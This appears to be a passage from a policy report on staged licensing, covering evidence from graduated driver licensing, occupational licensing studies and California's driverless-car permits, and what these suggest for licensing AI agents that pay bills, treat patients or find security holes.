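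The data covered about 500,000 teenage deaths from 1983 to 2014. At the minimum driving age, deaths in motor vehicles rose by 4.92 per 100,000 a year, or 44%, and deaths from all causes rose by 15%. In a separate survey, the share of teenagers with a license jumped by about 19 percentage points at that age, and the average teenager drove between 375 and 575 more miles a year, depending on how the researchers interpreted answers of "over 100" miles a week.

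If 100,000 teenagers each drive 375 more miles, they drive 37.5 million more miles, and 4.92 deaths over that distance is roughly 13 per 100 million miles. With the higher mileage estimate, the rate is about 9. Huh and Reif's working paper put the risk per additional mile at six to nine times the risk for adult drivers. A rule that removes even a small amount of solo driving by beginners can therefore prevent a noticeable number of deaths.

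Huh and Reif also found that deaths from poisoning, mostly drug overdoses, rose by 29% at the minimum driving age, with nearly all of the increase among girls. They suggest that a car lets teenagers get away from home and take risks without supervision. The number of deaths is small, about 0.3 per 100,000, but the finding shows that permission for one activity can change the risk of another.

### Less driving or better driving

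*Behavioral impact of graduated driver licensing on teenage driving risk and exposure* (Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway, 2010) examines whether GDL makes teenagers drive better or only drive less. Nobody had good data on how many teenagers were on the road in each state and year, so Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway inferred it from police records of crashes in 12 states from 1990 to 2005.

Their method uses crashes between two cars. Let *N* be the amount of teenage driving relative to adult driving, and let *θ* be a teenager's chance of causing a crash relative to an adult's. If drivers meet at random, encounters between two teenagers, between a teenager and an adult, and between two adults occur in the proportions *N*<sup>2</sup>, 2*N* and 1. The risk in each encounter is the sum of the two drivers' risks, which is 2*θ*, 1 + *θ* and 2. Multiplying these together and dividing by two gives the expected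 proportions of crashes:

teen–teen : teen–adult : adult–adult = *N*<sup>2</sup>*θ* : *N*(1 + *θ*) : 1.

An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose teenagers drive a tenth as much as adults and are three times as risky. The table compares the effects of a law that halved their driving with those of a law that made them as safe as adults.

| | Teen–teen crashes | Teen–adult crashes | Adult–adult crashes |
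|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law (*N* = 0.1, *θ* = 3) | 300 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Half as much teenage driving (*N* = 0.05, *θ* = 3) | 75 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Teenagers as safe as adults (*N* = 0.1, *θ* = 1) | 100 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Crashes between teenagers and adults can fall by half either because teenagers drive less or because they drive more safely. Crashes between two teenagers help distinguish these explanations because they fall further when teenagers drive less.

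The method has two weaknesses. The crash counts before the law would fit equally well if teenagers drove three times as much as assumed and were each a third as risky as an adult, so the researchers have to rely on other evidence that teenagers are the riskier group. Drivers also don't meet at random. Teenagers leave the same schools at the same hour, and the extra crashes between them make teenagers look safer relative to adults than they are. Comparing drivers within small areas and short periods reduces this problem but can't eliminate it, according to Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway's 2008 draft.

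They concluded that GDL reduced accidents at ages 15 to 17 by limiting how much teenagers drove, mainly at night. It did not improve how they drove, either under GDL or afterward. The 2008 draft had tentatively reported a lasting improvement, which the published version reversed, so the finding on later skill may depend on the method. The finding that teenagers drove less is easier to believe because other evidence agrees with it. Russell and colleagues found smaller effects per licensed driver, and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety attributes part of the long decline in crashes at 16 and 17 to the Great Recession, when young teenagers drove much less.

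Experience still matters. The RAC Foundation describes the "young driver problem" as a dilemma, because beginners need a lot of independent driving to become safe and that driving is itself dangerous. Supervised practice only partly avoids the dilemma, since a parent may spot the hazards that a learner most needs to notice alone. *Learning to Drive Safely*, a review of the learner period, notes that North American programs extended it from a few weeks to six months or more, but crash rates in the first months of driving alone remained high.

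The best hint of a lasting benefit in Russell and colleagues' review is a 2006 study by Rios of 21-year-olds in fatal crashes. Past speeding convictions were 61% less common among those who crashed in 2002, after GDL, than among those who crashed in 1997, before it. GDL may have produced more careful drivers, or this could be another effect of reduced exposure, since people who drive less as teenagers have fewer chances to get a speeding ticket.

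Maturity is the hardest mechanism to isolate. In McCartt and colleagues' study, a one-year delay in licensing was associated with a 13% lower fatal crash rate, but the delay also removed a year of driving. Figures from Public Health Post show more crashes among people who began driving at 18 than among those who began at 16, the opposite of what we would expect if maturity were the main benefit. Differences in training and family income might explain that, so age could still help somewhat.

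### Easy miles and snow

In *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Sivak and Schoettle (2015) examined whether graduated driver licensing would make sense for self-driving cars. They asked whether practice in easier conditions would prepare the cars for three situations that are hard for new drivers.

Many states ban phone use by new drivers, who must concentrate on steering and braking until both become automatic. Self-driving software has no such limit on its attention, even in its first mile. Driving at night or in snow requires sensors that work in those conditions, and no amount of driving in daylight or clear weather will improve a car's sensors. Sivak and Schoettle concluded that a self-driving car either has the hardware and software a situation requires or does not, and that experience in other situations will not supply them.

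They still saw a use for a restricted license. A manufacturer might be confident in its cars except at night and in snow. The car could then pass a test for the conditions it can handle and get a provisional license that excludes the others. Once the manufacturer had better sensors or software, the updated car could take an unrestricted test. Human beginners usually move to the next stage because enough time has passed, whereas the car would move only after passing a test of a new ability.

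Sivak and Schoettle also noted that driving exams leave out some essential skills because every human applicant has them. An examiner doesn't need to check whether a teenager can recognize a fallen power line or a flooded road, but a computer might fail to recognize either.

Sivak and Schoettle's distinction between having an ability and lacking it is too sharp for software that learns from data. A developer can use millions of miles on dry streets to train a model that predicts pedestrians better, and some of that improvement may carry over to snow. They accept that machine learning is essential to developing these cars. But a weaker form of their main point still holds. A particular car usually improves when the developer installs a newly trained version, not as it drives, and nobody knows how much of the improvement applies in snow until someone tests the car there.

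The same reasoning applies to the bill-paying agent. If it pays the same six companies correctly for a year, that is good evidence that it can keep paying them, but poor evidence of what it will do with a letter claiming to be from a new landlord, which could come from a thief.

### What the mechanisms predict for copies of one agent

Each mechanism would work differently for AI agents than for teenagers, because teenage drivers differ in their habits, while a million households that use the same version of an agent have, in effect, one driver.

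Limiting exposure should work at least as well for agents as for teenagers, because it does not require the agent to learn anything. If the agent makes mistakes at a constant rate, halving the number of payments it makes halves its mistakes, but also halves the benefit. That loss matters if the agent was already more reliable than the people it replaced, whereas a beginner who stays home seldom leaves the driving to someone worse.

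Limits on the number of copies are especially valuable when the copies share faults. Suppose a million households each pay $1,000 in rent through their own copy of an AI agent. If each copy independently had a 1% chance of sending the money to the wrong account, about 10,000 households would lose a total of $10 million. If the copies were instead identical, with a 1% chance that a new version misdirects every payment, the average loss would still be $10 million, but the actual loss would be either nothing or $1 billion. If the first stage of the license allowed only 1,000 households, the same fault would cost $1 million, and the developer could fix it before it affected anyone else. Graduated driver licensing has no equivalent benefit, because one teenager's crash does not reveal what is wrong with all the others.

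The benefit depends on the fault appearing during the first stage. If the fault affects only payments to new payees, and the first stage allows only familiar ones, the trial won't reveal it. If the license then lets all million agents pay new payees on the same day, all the losses will occur in the second stage. This would be a more extreme version of what may have happened at 18, because teenagers reach that age on different days and so the increase in crashes is gradual. An authority could introduce the risk gradually too, by returning to 1,000 households each time it allows a new kind of payment. It could also judge the license on total losses across all stages.

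Learning under supervision would also work differently for AI agents. A teenager who brakes too late learns from the mistake, but other teenagers do not. Most deployed agents do not change when a household corrects a payment. The correction helps only if the developer collects it and uses it to improve the next version, which then benefits every household. A supervised stage would therefore produce learning only if the license required the developer to use what the supervision revealed. Masten's results on supervised hours are a reason not to simply require a certain amount of supervision and assume that improvement will follow.

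The same update can spread a new fault to every copy overnight. As suggested in Section 3, an agent could drop back a stage after a large change, but with a million copies it would be easier to give the new version to a few thousand households first and leave the rest on the old one. If the developer chose those households at random, comparing error rates between the two groups would test the new version better than any study has tested GDL.

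A teenager matures while waiting a year for a license, but a given version of an agent does not change, so waiting alone should not make it safer. It may even be less safe afterward, since thieves will have had a year to invent new kinds of fake invoices. A delay could still help if outside researchers used the time to look for faults, but that is a reason to require testing rather than waiting.

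For this reason, a learner period for agents should be defined by the cases an agent handles instead of by months. A thousand households with six bills each would produce 6,000 supervised payments in a month, twice as many as the test in Section 3 needed to rule out an error rate above one in a thousand. Some problems, such as annual rent increases and tax bills, take longer to appear, and the license could list these as cases the agent must handle before it advances.

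Developers might also avoid the stages, as some teenagers seem to. If the license covered only products sold as payment agents, a company could sell a general assistant that also paid bills. Like an 18-year-old with a first license, the assistant would skip the learner period and face no limits. Licensing the activity of making payments, however the product is sold, would close most of this gap.

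An authority could also use stages to identify agents it should not promote, but the driving studies hardly test this use. Most of GDL's main components are minimum ages, holding periods, practice hours and limits on driving. Some states also require a record free of crashes and convictions before a driver can advance, though Masten and colleagues call this a less recognized part of GDL. Their 2015 analysis could not establish how well individual components work. The crash results are therefore good evidence that limits reduce harm while they apply, but they provide very little evidence on whether a clean record at one stage predicts safety at the next.

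## Whether occupational licensing raises quality or restricts entry

Occupational licensing usually means fewer workers and higher prices, and most researchers who have studied its effect on quality have found little or no improvement. The main exception is midwifery in the early 20th century, when licensing laws seem to have saved mothers' lives. This research bears on whether a requirement at the start picks out those who will do good work later, a question the driving studies left open.

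### Why a minimum standard can help

The usual economic argument for licensing begins with *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which describes a used-car market where sellers know how good their cars are and buyers don't. Suppose the cars are worth anywhere from nothing to $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car ought to be sold. But at a price of $1,200, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,200 will sell. Those cars are worth $600 on average to their owners and $900 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,200. If the price drops to $900, the owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the rest are worth only $675 on average to buyers. At any price, the cars on offer are worth less than that price to buyers, so no cars are sold.

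Trade resumes if a law bars the sale of any car worth less than $1,000 to its owner. At a price of $2,000, all the remaining owners will sell, and the average car is worth $2,250 to a buyer. But the law also blocks the sale of half the cars, even though each is worth more to buyers than to its owner. An honest inspection report on every car would have let people trade them all. Akerlof listed licensing as one of several ways to reduce uncertainty about quality, along with guarantees, brand names and chains.

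Leland applied this reasoning to licenses in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). He showed that quality tends to deteriorate in such markets and that a minimum standard makes people better off in some of them. However, a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high.

An example with invented numbers shows why. A town has 100 electricians, who do one job each, and customers cannot tell the good ones from the bad. The amount that 200 customers would pay for a job of average quality falls evenly from $100 for the keenest to nothing for the last, so 100 jobs sell for $50 each. A modest standard removes the worst 20 electricians and raises what the keenest customer would pay to $160. A strict standard removes 40 and raises it to $190.

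| Standard | Electricians | Price of a job | Electricians' total income | Customers' total gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $50 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| Modest | 80 | $96 | $7,680 | $2,560 | $10,240 |
| Strict | 60 | $133 | $7,980 | $1,710 | $9,690 |

The customers' gain is the value they place on the jobs minus what they pay. The modest standard is best for the town, and customers do slightly better under it than with no standard. But the electricians would choose the strict standard, because those who remain earn $133 instead of $96. Under the strict standard, the extra quality is worth less than the work the town loses, and most of that loss falls on customers and the 20 additional electricians who have to find another trade.

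Leland accepted that certification would probably work better than a license even where a license helps, according to the blog Healthcare Economist. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger confirmed that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable and concluded that hidden quality alone does not justify one.

The economist Jonathan Berk, whose work Stanford GSB (2018) described, raises a more radical objection. He points out that prices fall when customers know that some practitioners are charlatans, so customers already get a discount for the risk. Forcing the charlatans out reduces competition and raises prices, and in Berk's model customers end up worse off. The argument depends on customers having a fair idea of how common charlatans are. It also treats a lower price as adequate compensation for a bad result, which is reasonable for a badly painted room but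 much less so for a fatal infection.

### Fewer workers and higher prices

Many occupations require a license in some US states but not others. Minnesota licenses dental assistants, for example, and Wisconsin doesn't. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, used such differences to estimate the effects of licensing. From a national survey of workers, they calculated the share of people in each occupation and state who held a license. They then tested whether pay and employment were unusual where that share was unusually high, after allowing for what was typical of the occupation and of the state.

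Moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed raised wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and reduced employment by 29%. Licensed workers had about 0.4 more years of schooling. They also started work later than the extra schooling would explain, so much of the time needed to get a license seems to be spent outside school.

Kleiner and Soltas inferred from workers' and customers' choices whether licensing made them better off. If fewer people enter an occupation even though it pays more, the higher pay must not make up for the burden of getting the license. If customers spend less in total on the occupation's services, they must value the improvement in the work at less than the increase in price. By this reasoning, higher pay made up for only about 60% of the burden of the required training. Customers valued the work more, but only enough to offset 80% of the increase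 in price. The overall loss was about 12% of the value that workers and customers would otherwise have gained from the occupation, and workers bore 70% of the loss.

The method assumes that customers judge the work correctly and that it affects nobody else, so it leaves out two of the main reasons for licensing. Kleiner and Soltas give the example of construction, where a passerby may be hurt by work that someone else paid for. Their estimates also apply only to occupations that some states license and others don't, which excludes physicians and lawyers.

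They could only extrapolate for those occupations. The more states licensed an occupation, the more licensing raised the amount customers would pay. Extending the trend, they estimated that licensing would add nothing to the value of work that no state licenses and 50% to the value of work that every state licenses. A 50% increase is enough for licensing to make people better off on the whole, but nobody can check that estimate directly because no state lets unlicensed people practice medicine.

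Blair and Chung (2018), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, compared counties on either side of a state border where only one state licensed the occupation. This is a fairer comparison than one between whole states because neighboring counties tend to have similar economies. Licensing reduced the number of workers by 17% to 27%. The true reduction may be somewhat smaller, because a barber who moves across the border to avoid a license lowers the count on one side and raises it on the other. Even so, two quite different methods indicate that licensing keeps out a substantial share of the people who would otherwise do the work.

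### Little gain among teachers, accountants and contractors

By 1999, 41 states required new public school teachers to pass a standardized test. In *Does teacher testing raise teacher quality?*, Angrist and Guryan (2007) used three rounds of a national survey, from 1987 to 2000, to study what changed as states adopted these tests. Teachers' pay rose, by 3% to 5% according to NBER's *Teacher Certification Raises Salaries but not Quality* (2003), which summarized an earlier version of the paper. But Angrist and Guryan found no sign that new teachers came from more selective colleges or were more likely to teach a subject they had studied. The share of new teachers who were Hispanic fell. The survey didn't measure how much students learned, so the study could have missed improvements in teaching.

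Angrist and Guryan describe three ways in which a test can change who gets hired. It screens out some weak applicants. It also excludes some good ones who happen to fail, because no test is perfectly accurate. And it discourages people from applying, sometimes the best people most of all. In their model, an applicant who doesn't mind risk takes the test only if

*p*(*w* − *a*) ≥ *c*,

where *p* is the chance of passing, *w* is a teacher's salary, *a* is what the applicant could earn elsewhere and *c* is the cost of preparing.

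Suppose teaching pays $50,000 and preparing for the licensing test costs $2,000. A strong applicant has a 90% chance of passing and another job offer at $48,000. The expected gain from taking the test is 90% of the $2,000 difference in pay, or $1,800, which is less than the cost of preparing, so this applicant takes the other job. A weaker applicant with a 50% chance of passing and an offer of $40,000 has an expected gain of $5,000 before the cost of preparing, and takes the test.

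More recent evidence on teachers is similar. The Archbridge Institute, a think tank, found that tougher tests reduced enrollment in teacher training and the number of new licenses, and that shortages were then reported in more subjects and regions. It found little evidence that students did better. The institute recommends that states require proof that an entry test predicts good teaching. Some assessments could probably meet this requirement. Cowan and Goldhaber (2018), who studied a licensing exam for experienced teachers in Washington State, note that assessments of teachers' performance often predict how effective they are.

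Accounting offers a cleaner test of schooling requirements. Starting with Florida in the 1980s, US states raised the education required of certified public accountants (CPAs) from 120 credit hours to 150, adding about a fifth year of college. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021) compared universities in states that had adopted the rule with those in states that had not yet adopted it. The rule reduced the number of first-time CPA exam candidates by 15%. The missing candidates included people who would have passed all four parts at one sitting and people who would have failed them all.

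Barrios collected the online résumés of more than 23,000 CPAs to find out whether the remaining accountants were better. Those who had met the 150-hour rule were promoted no faster than the others and stayed no longer at their firms or in public accounting, and the job descriptions on their résumés were no better written. Promotion is an indirect measure of quality, but it can reflect some differences between accountants, since those with a master's degree were promoted faster.

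The result was likely disappointing in part because most states didn't specify what students should study in the extra 30 hours. A student could satisfy the rule with a second major or with unrelated courses outside any degree. The rule probably most affected students who could least afford another year. *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets* (Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter, 2023) found that entry fell 13% more among minority candidates than among others, and traced part of the difference to family income and financial aid.

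At least half the states are now relaxing the accounting rule by creating routes to a license that require less education and let experience replace some college credits, according to Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants?*. The article also describes a March 2026 working paper by Anthony Le and Parth Shah, who found that accountants in states that required more accounting courses earned less and were less likely to move into other kinds of work. If that is right, the rule made training expensive and also made it harder for accountants to leave the field.

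Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied transactions on a large online platform where people hire workers such as electricians and painters for home repairs. The platform verified and displayed workers' licenses, and the researchers used the timing of this display to test whether a license attracted customers. Customers cared much more about reviews than about licenses. In states with stricter licensing rules, fewer workers competed for each job and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied.

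This research shows that reviews can serve much of the purpose of a license when customers can judge the result for themselves, as they can with a paint job. It doesn't show that licensing electricians is useless, because customer satisfaction is a poor measure of electrical wiring, which may look fine for years before it starts a fire.

### Fewer deaths in childbirth

The strongest evidence that licensing can improve quality comes from midwifery in the early 1900s, when about 700 American women died for every 100,000 live births. The leading cause was puerperal fever, an infection that midwives and doctors often spread with unwashed hands. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War, and in most states anyone could call herself a midwife.

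Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states required midwives to be licensed. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared how maternal deaths changed in states with a licensing law and in states without one. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%. If the whole reduction came from births that midwives attended, mothers' risk of death at those births fell by about 18%.

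Medicine was improving everywhere in these years, so Anderson and colleagues checked whether states that licensed midwives were also becoming safer for other reasons. Maternal deaths were not falling faster in these states before the laws took effect. Deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth didn't fall when the laws took effect, though they would have if doctors and families had simply become more careful about germs. The researchers also looked for signs that doctors and midwives were hiding maternal deaths under other causes, and found none.

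The laws' requirements varied widely. California required graduation from a recognized school of midwifery and an examination. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, and on whether they called a doctor in difficult cases. In South Carolina, a midwife received basic instruction and attended four births under a public health nurse's supervision. Even the least demanding laws reduced deaths by about 5%. The reduction looked larger where states required graduation from a midwifery school, but the difference could have been due to chance.

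The effect was also larger in cities, where officials reportedly enforced the laws more strictly. In the countryside it was too small to distinguish from zero. Licensing does not appear to have created a shortage, since the number of women listed as midwives in the census rose slightly, if it changed at all. But the census probably missed most of the untrained women who helped at one or two births a year, so nobody knows how many of them stopped.

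Anderson and colleagues also point out that these laws, unlike those in most modern research, introduced licensing where there had been no regulation at all. The 150-hour rule, for example, added a year of training for accountants who already had to earn a degree and pass an exam. Many of the disappointing results come from tightening an existing system, and the first basic requirement could plausibly do more good than the tenth. Anderson and colleagues describe a study of dentists that fits this pattern. Air Force recruits who grew up in the states with the strictest dental licensing had no better teeth than other recruits, although basic dental work cost more in those states.

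### Which tasks a licensed person may do

The early midwifery laws also limited what midwives could do. Seven states, including New York and California, barred them from using forceps or giving anesthesia or drugs. New Jersey and Washington required them to call a physician if labor became abnormal. Anderson and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of these limits from those of training, but deaths from both puerperal fever and other complications fell, as one would expect if midwives were cleaner, intervened less and called for help sooner.

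Such limits, called scope-of-practice laws, are the closest human counterpart to a capability license because they remove one ability and leave the rest of the job unchanged. In the US they matter most for nurse practitioners, nurses with graduate training who can diagnose and treat patients. Some states have let them examine a child but not prescribe a controlled drug, such as a strong painkiller, while others allow both.

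Anderson and colleagues report that a 2016 study by Kleiner and others found that well-child visits (routine checkups) cost more where nurse practitioners could not prescribe controlled drugs, and that infant mortality was no lower there. Kleiner and his co-authors estimated the price difference at 3% to 16%. Infant mortality is a blunt measure of the restriction's benefits, because few infant deaths have anything to do with who may prescribe a controlled drug. The study is good evidence that the restriction made routine care more expensive and weaker evidence that it had no benefit.

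Research on nurse-midwives uses more direct measures of their work. *Competitive Effects of Scope of Practice Restrictions* (Markowitz and others, 2017) examined laws that require nurse-midwives to practice under a physician's supervision. According to Anderson and colleagues, supervision made no detectable difference to birth weight, the length of pregnancy or injuries at birth, but it made cesarean sections more likely.

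*The Productivity of Professions* (David Chan and Yiqun Chen, 2022) is less favorable to nurse practitioners. It studied 44 US Veterans Health Administration emergency departments where nurse practitioners could treat patients without a physician's supervision. Patients who arrived when more nurse practitioners were on duty were more likely to see one, regardless of their condition, so the comparison is close to random. Nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11% longer than physicians' patients and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions over the next 30 days. The gap was wider for complicated and severe cases.

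The two results are compatible because they concern different tasks. Giving a healthy child a checkup requires much less judgment than treating a patient who arrives with chest pain and four other conditions. A state could reasonably let nurse practitioners do checkups alone and require them to pass complicated emergencies to a physician. Chan and Chen also compared nurse practitioners with physicians who were available in the same building. In a rural clinic that has lost its physicians, the alternative to an independent nurse practitioner may be a long drive or no treatment, so the nurse practitioner could be a clear improvement.

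Chan and Chen found even larger differences within each profession than between the two. Many nurse practitioners did better than many physicians. A law that assigns tasks by degree will therefore exclude many people who would do better than many of those it allows. If an authority could measure each person's results at each task, it would have little reason to rely on the degree, but such measurement is rarely practical for humans. A physician may see too few patients with a particular condition in a year for anyone to judge how well they treat it.

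Changing a scope can also make a service available that was illegal or hard to get. Kiser (2024) studied what happened when US states began to license midwives who are not nurses. Home births rose by 20% to 30%, and Kiser found little evidence that the health of mothers or babies changed. The increase was greatest among college-educated women and low-risk pregnancies. This supports the claim in Section 3 that a license can widen access, but the safety result applies mainly to the people who chose to use the new service. Similarly, if healthy patients with minor complaints were the first to use a licensed medical agent, good results would be limited evidence of how well it would treat the very sick.

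### When licenses helped

Midwifery in 1900 differed from modern teaching, accounting and home repair in several ways, so one success there can't show which differences mattered. Three of them are plausible explanations in theory, and the rest of the evidence gives each some support.

Licensing is probably more useful where a mistake could kill someone, as in delivering a baby, than where it only costs money to fix, as in painting. The estimates by Kleiner and Soltas roughly fit this, because licensing seems to add most value in the occupations that most states license, and mistakes in many of those occupations injure people.

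Buyers can judge the quality of some services more easily than others. A family had no way to tell whether a midwife's hands carried an infection, but online customers can see whether a painter did a neat job, and they rely on reviews instead of licenses.

Licensing requirements seem more likely to improve quality when they are closely tied to performance. The midwifery laws focused on clean hands and recognizing danger, both closely connected to what killed women, while the accounting rule required 30 more credit hours in almost any subject. Schooling may also help when it teaches the work itself, as it did in the midwifery schools, which may have saved additional lives. The driving studies suggest the same distinction, since limits on night driving had a measurable benefit but required practice hours did not.

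Kleiner and Soltas note that existing licenses vary widely in how much they rely on tests or on training. An American adult can qualify to drive a tractor-trailer by passing a medical exam, a knowledge test and a road test, while an electrician needs several years of classes and apprenticeship. Both approaches are defensible, because a road test covers much of what a truck driver does, and it would be hard to examine an electrician on every kind of building.

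### What carries over to AI agents

The conditions apply unevenly to the three kinds of agent discussed so far.

| Condition | Agent that pays household bills | Agent that treats patients | Agent that finds security holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Usually modest, and money can repair it | Sometimes permanent | Possibly very large, and mostly to strangers |
| Quality hidden from the buyer | Partly, since a late bill is obvious but an overpayment may not be | Mostly | Less so, since the buyer can see what it finds |
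| Authority can test the work itself | Yes, on thousands of bills | Partly, since health outcomes take time | Yes for skill, but not for the user's intentions |

AI agents differ most from people in how thoroughly they can be tested. A teacher can't take the same exam a thousand times, so some good teachers fail and some poor ones pass by chance. An agent can take a very long test overnight, which almost removes this problem if the licensing authority designs the test sensibly.

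The test in Section 3, which ruled out error rates above one in a thousand by requiring 3,000 bills without a mistake, illustrates the difference. Suppose a good agent makes one mistake in 2,000 bills. Its chance of passing is

(1 − 1/2,000)<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 22%,

so the test would reject this agent nearly four times out of five although it is twice as accurate as the law requires. Now suppose the test has 30,000 bills and allows up to 20 mistakes. The same agent would pass about 92% of the time. An agent that made one mistake in 1,000 bills would pass only about 4% of the time, compared with 5% on the short test. The longer test is therefore much fairer to good applicants, and it protects customers from agents that miss the standard at least as well.

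Making a test longer or repeating it doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. Angrist and Guryan describe evidence that one widely used teacher test favored graduates of education schools, even though these students were academically weak. The test may have rewarded familiarity with what those schools taught. An agent could similarly score highly on old electricity bills because its developer trained it on bills like them, then fail on a handwritten note from a landlord. The authority would need to use cases the developer had not seen and compare test results with mistakes in real use. Few occupational boards have made that comparison, but an authority that received the logs of licensed agents could make it every year and drop any requirement that didn't predict fewer mistakes.

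A teacher bears the whole cost of preparing for a licensing exam, but a company spreads the cost of a license over all its customers, so the cost of applying would discourage small companies most. If an application costs $200,000, that is 20 cents per household for a service with a million subscribers and $200 per household for a startup with a thousand. The startup might give up, even if its agent were better. A cheap automated test would reduce this problem. Requiring a minimum number of compliance staff or volume of documents would make it worse and, like the extra year of college required of accountants, would have no clear connection with the work.

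Entry restrictions would also cause different harms for AI than for occupations. When a state excludes 29% of the people in an occupation, less work gets done, because each person can only work so many hours. Software has no such limit, so a single licensed bill-paying agent could serve every household in the country. It would therefore be hard to tell from the number of licensed agents, or of payments made, that a standard was too strict. The harms would be higher prices, slower improvement and the loss of unusual products for small groups of customers. Leland's warning about professions still applies, since a few licensed companies would gain from a standard that kept new competitors out.

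Copying also strengthens one argument for a minimum standard. According to Healthcare Economist, the case for such standards in Leland's model is stronger when quality is cheap to provide. Correcting a fault in an AI agent improves the service for everyone who uses it, whereas training an electrician to work more safely improves only that electrician's work. A standard that would be too expensive for a human occupation could therefore be reasonable for software.

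Customers may have less need for a license with ordinary agents, because customers can pool their experience. A painter might have 40 reviews, each from a different job, whereas a million people could use the same version of a bill-paying agent, and a common fault would soon show up in its ratings. Ratings would be less useful just after an update, when they described the previous version, and they would rarely reveal overpayments too small for users to notice. For household bills, a published error rate might therefore achieve most of what a license would, as an inspection report would for used cars.

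Medical agents look more like midwives in 1900, and an authority can test at least part of their work directly. The research on nurse practitioners suggests that an authority should set an agent's scope by case difficulty as well as task type. An agent might handle a repeat visit for stable high blood pressure alone, but refer a patient who also had kidney disease and new symptoms.

These studies hardly address the main difficulty with licensing an agent that finds security holes, which is judging the user's intentions. The closest equivalents in occupational licensing are character requirements. Many of the early midwifery laws required "good moral character", and Blair and Chung used a database of 16,343 legal restrictions on people with criminal records who want an occupational license. Their research measures how licensing affects who works in an occupation, but not whether excluding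 people with criminal records prevents harm, so it offers little guidance on whether an authority could tell a security researcher from a thief.

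## Driverless cars and prescription renewals as staged licenses for machines

California already permits driverless cars in stages, and Utah does the same for an AI system that renews prescriptions. In both programs, a human checks everything the machine does at first, and the checks become lighter as the machine builds up a record. The early stages are good at revealing common faults before they hurt many people. They are far too short to show that a machine rarely makes a fatal mistake, and that evidence has to come later, when the public is already using the machine.

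### California's three permits

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on April 28, 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test its vehicles first with a safety driver, who takes over when necessary, and then with nobody at the wheel before it can apply to deploy them commercially. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, and heavy trucks, which the state previously barred, must complete 500,000.

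The company also needs a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department asks for a full description of this argument but not all the supporting evidence, which may be very long and technical. The department doesn't prescribe a standard, because no single one covers automated driving, so each company explains which standards and methods it chose. This lets companies adopt better engineering methods, but it makes applications hard to compare, and an examiner who doesn't ask for more will rely on the company's own summary.

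A permit covers driving only under certain conditions. Heavy trucks, for example, generally may not use local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, except on a direct route to somewhere like a depot or charging station. After granting a permit, the department can also limit how many vehicles a company runs, how fast they go, and where and in what weather they drive. It can therefore move a company partway back, as Section 3 suggested for an agent after a large software update.

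The rules also change what companies report. Previously, companies counted every "disengagement", each time the automated system switched off during a test. The department dropped this measure because it included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave little insight into safety. Companies now report system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles driven. Police can also send them a notice when a car breaks a traffic law.

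### Fewer crashes with nobody at the wheel

The best crash data come from Waymo, a sister company of Google. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the cars' crash rates with estimated rates for human drivers on similar streets in the same areas.

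| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or worse | 85% lower |
| Any injury, with a pedestrian | 92% lower |
| Any injury, with a cyclist | 82% lower |
| Any injury, with another vehicle at an intersection | 96% lower |

Ordinary errors in the method could not easily explain differences this large. Waymo's employees did the analysis, but federal rules required the company to report its crashes, so outsiders can check much of the data. The human figures are less certain, because many minor crashes go unreported and researchers have to estimate how many. Underreporting matters less for serious injuries, though that row of the table is based on a small number of crashes. The study covered surface streets in cities with little snow.

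The study covered too few miles to reliably compare death rates. At the national average of roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths over the same distance, so even zero deaths would have been weak evidence that the driverless cars were safer.

Abdel-Aty and Ding, who do not work for a driverless-car company, reached a more mixed conclusion in *Nature Communications* in 2024. They matched crashes of automated vehicles with similar crashes of human-driven ones. Automated vehicles did better in most situations, but worse at dawn or dusk (by a factor of about five) and when turning (by a factor of about two). The data did not include miles driven, so these factors compare the conditions in which automated vehicles and people crash, not how often they crash per mile. The results still suggest that an authority should ask about lighting and turns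 separately instead of accepting one overall rate.

### Permits or engineering

During the period that Kusano and colleagues studied, Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in both San Francisco and Phoenix. If California's permits had produced this record, we would expect the cars to do worse in states with lighter rules. Arizona mainly required a company to certify that its cars could obey traffic law and come to a safe stop if the system failed. Texas required no state permit for a driverless car, and neither state set a minimum number of test miles.

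Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, nearly three years before California let it charge for driverless rides. This timing makes it less likely that California's permit rules improved the cars everywhere, even though Waymo uses much the same software in each city. The permits also did not reliably identify good companies, since Waymo's rival Cruise had passed through California's stages before the state suspended Cruise's permits in 2023.

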